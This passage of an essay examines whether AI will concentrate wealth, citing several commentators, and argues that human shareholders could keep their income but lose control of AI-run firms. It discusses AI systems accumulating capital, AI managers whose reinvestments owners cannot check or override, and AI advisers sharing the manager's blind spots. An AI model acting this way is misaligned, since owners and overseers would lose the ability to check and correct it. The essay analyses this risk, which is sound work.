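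The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the essay and the debate about it are hard to follow because they involve several questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who really pays a tax on capital. Separating these questions is useful because workers could lose most of their income without fortunes becoming permanent, if fortunes still changed hands quickly.

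The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the premise, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He sees a contradiction in predicting that AI will dominate everything while property laws stay the same. He also expects people to find new valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them.

One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the first objection in a comment on the essay, arguing that AI systems, not rich families, will probably end up with the capital. AI systems would understand new kinds of assets sooner than human investors, so the human share would fall towards zero. The researcher also rejects the idea that people could keep their influence through their ability to do harm. A biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and a government that feared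 its citizens would have a reason to restrict them.

The objection from property law seems decisive against any promise that today's rich will stay rich for centuries. Like the retirees in Hanson's comparison, their heirs would depend on more capable systems to keep honouring their claims. The objection matters less over a few decades, when courts and governments would still mostly consist of people.

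### Income without control

Even a secure owner may not have much power over what she owns. A share normally carries a claim on the firm's profits and a vote on who runs it. An owner who diversifies keeps her claim on profits but loses most of her influence over any one firm. In 2023, $10 billion would have bought most of an average American listed company, worth $11.35 billion, or about 0.02% of every American listed company. Spreading the money is much safer, but no board would change its plans for a shareholder with 0.02%. Rockefeller was unusual because the court gave him a stake of nearly 30% in dozens of companies at once.

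Small shareholders can still influence a firm together by voting out directors or selling to a buyer who will. Both require someone who can tell whether the firm is badly run. As Patel has argued, shareholders of an AI-run firm might know as little as they do now while its managers know nearly everything.

Suppose such a firm earns 10% a year on its assets, pays its shareholders 2% and reinvests the rest. After fifty years it has 47 times the assets it started with. Its managers say the investments are necessary, and no human shareholder can check whether they are. The shares are worth far more on paper, but an owner can spend that gain only by selling to somebody who can't direct the firm either. The managers also decide how much profit to pay out, so the owners' income depends on them.

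Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines the extreme case of corporations "controlled by nobody but themselves". One step towards them would be an investment fund run entirely by software, which takes people's money and returns more of it years later. Its investors might be very happy with the returns, but they would have no say in its decisions.

Owners keep control of a firm as long as they can find out what it is doing, get a competent judgement of it from someone the firm doesn't influence, and replace the manager even if the manager resists. The owners of today's AI-run shops can do all three because the shops are small and people still carry out the decisions. Owners of much larger firms could hire their own AI advisers, but an adviser running on the same model as the manager might miss the same problems.

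Owners could also leave their shares to an AI-managed fund, which could follow what the firms did and would have enough votes to replace their managers. The fund's human beneficiaries would then find the fund as hard to oversee as they had found the firms.
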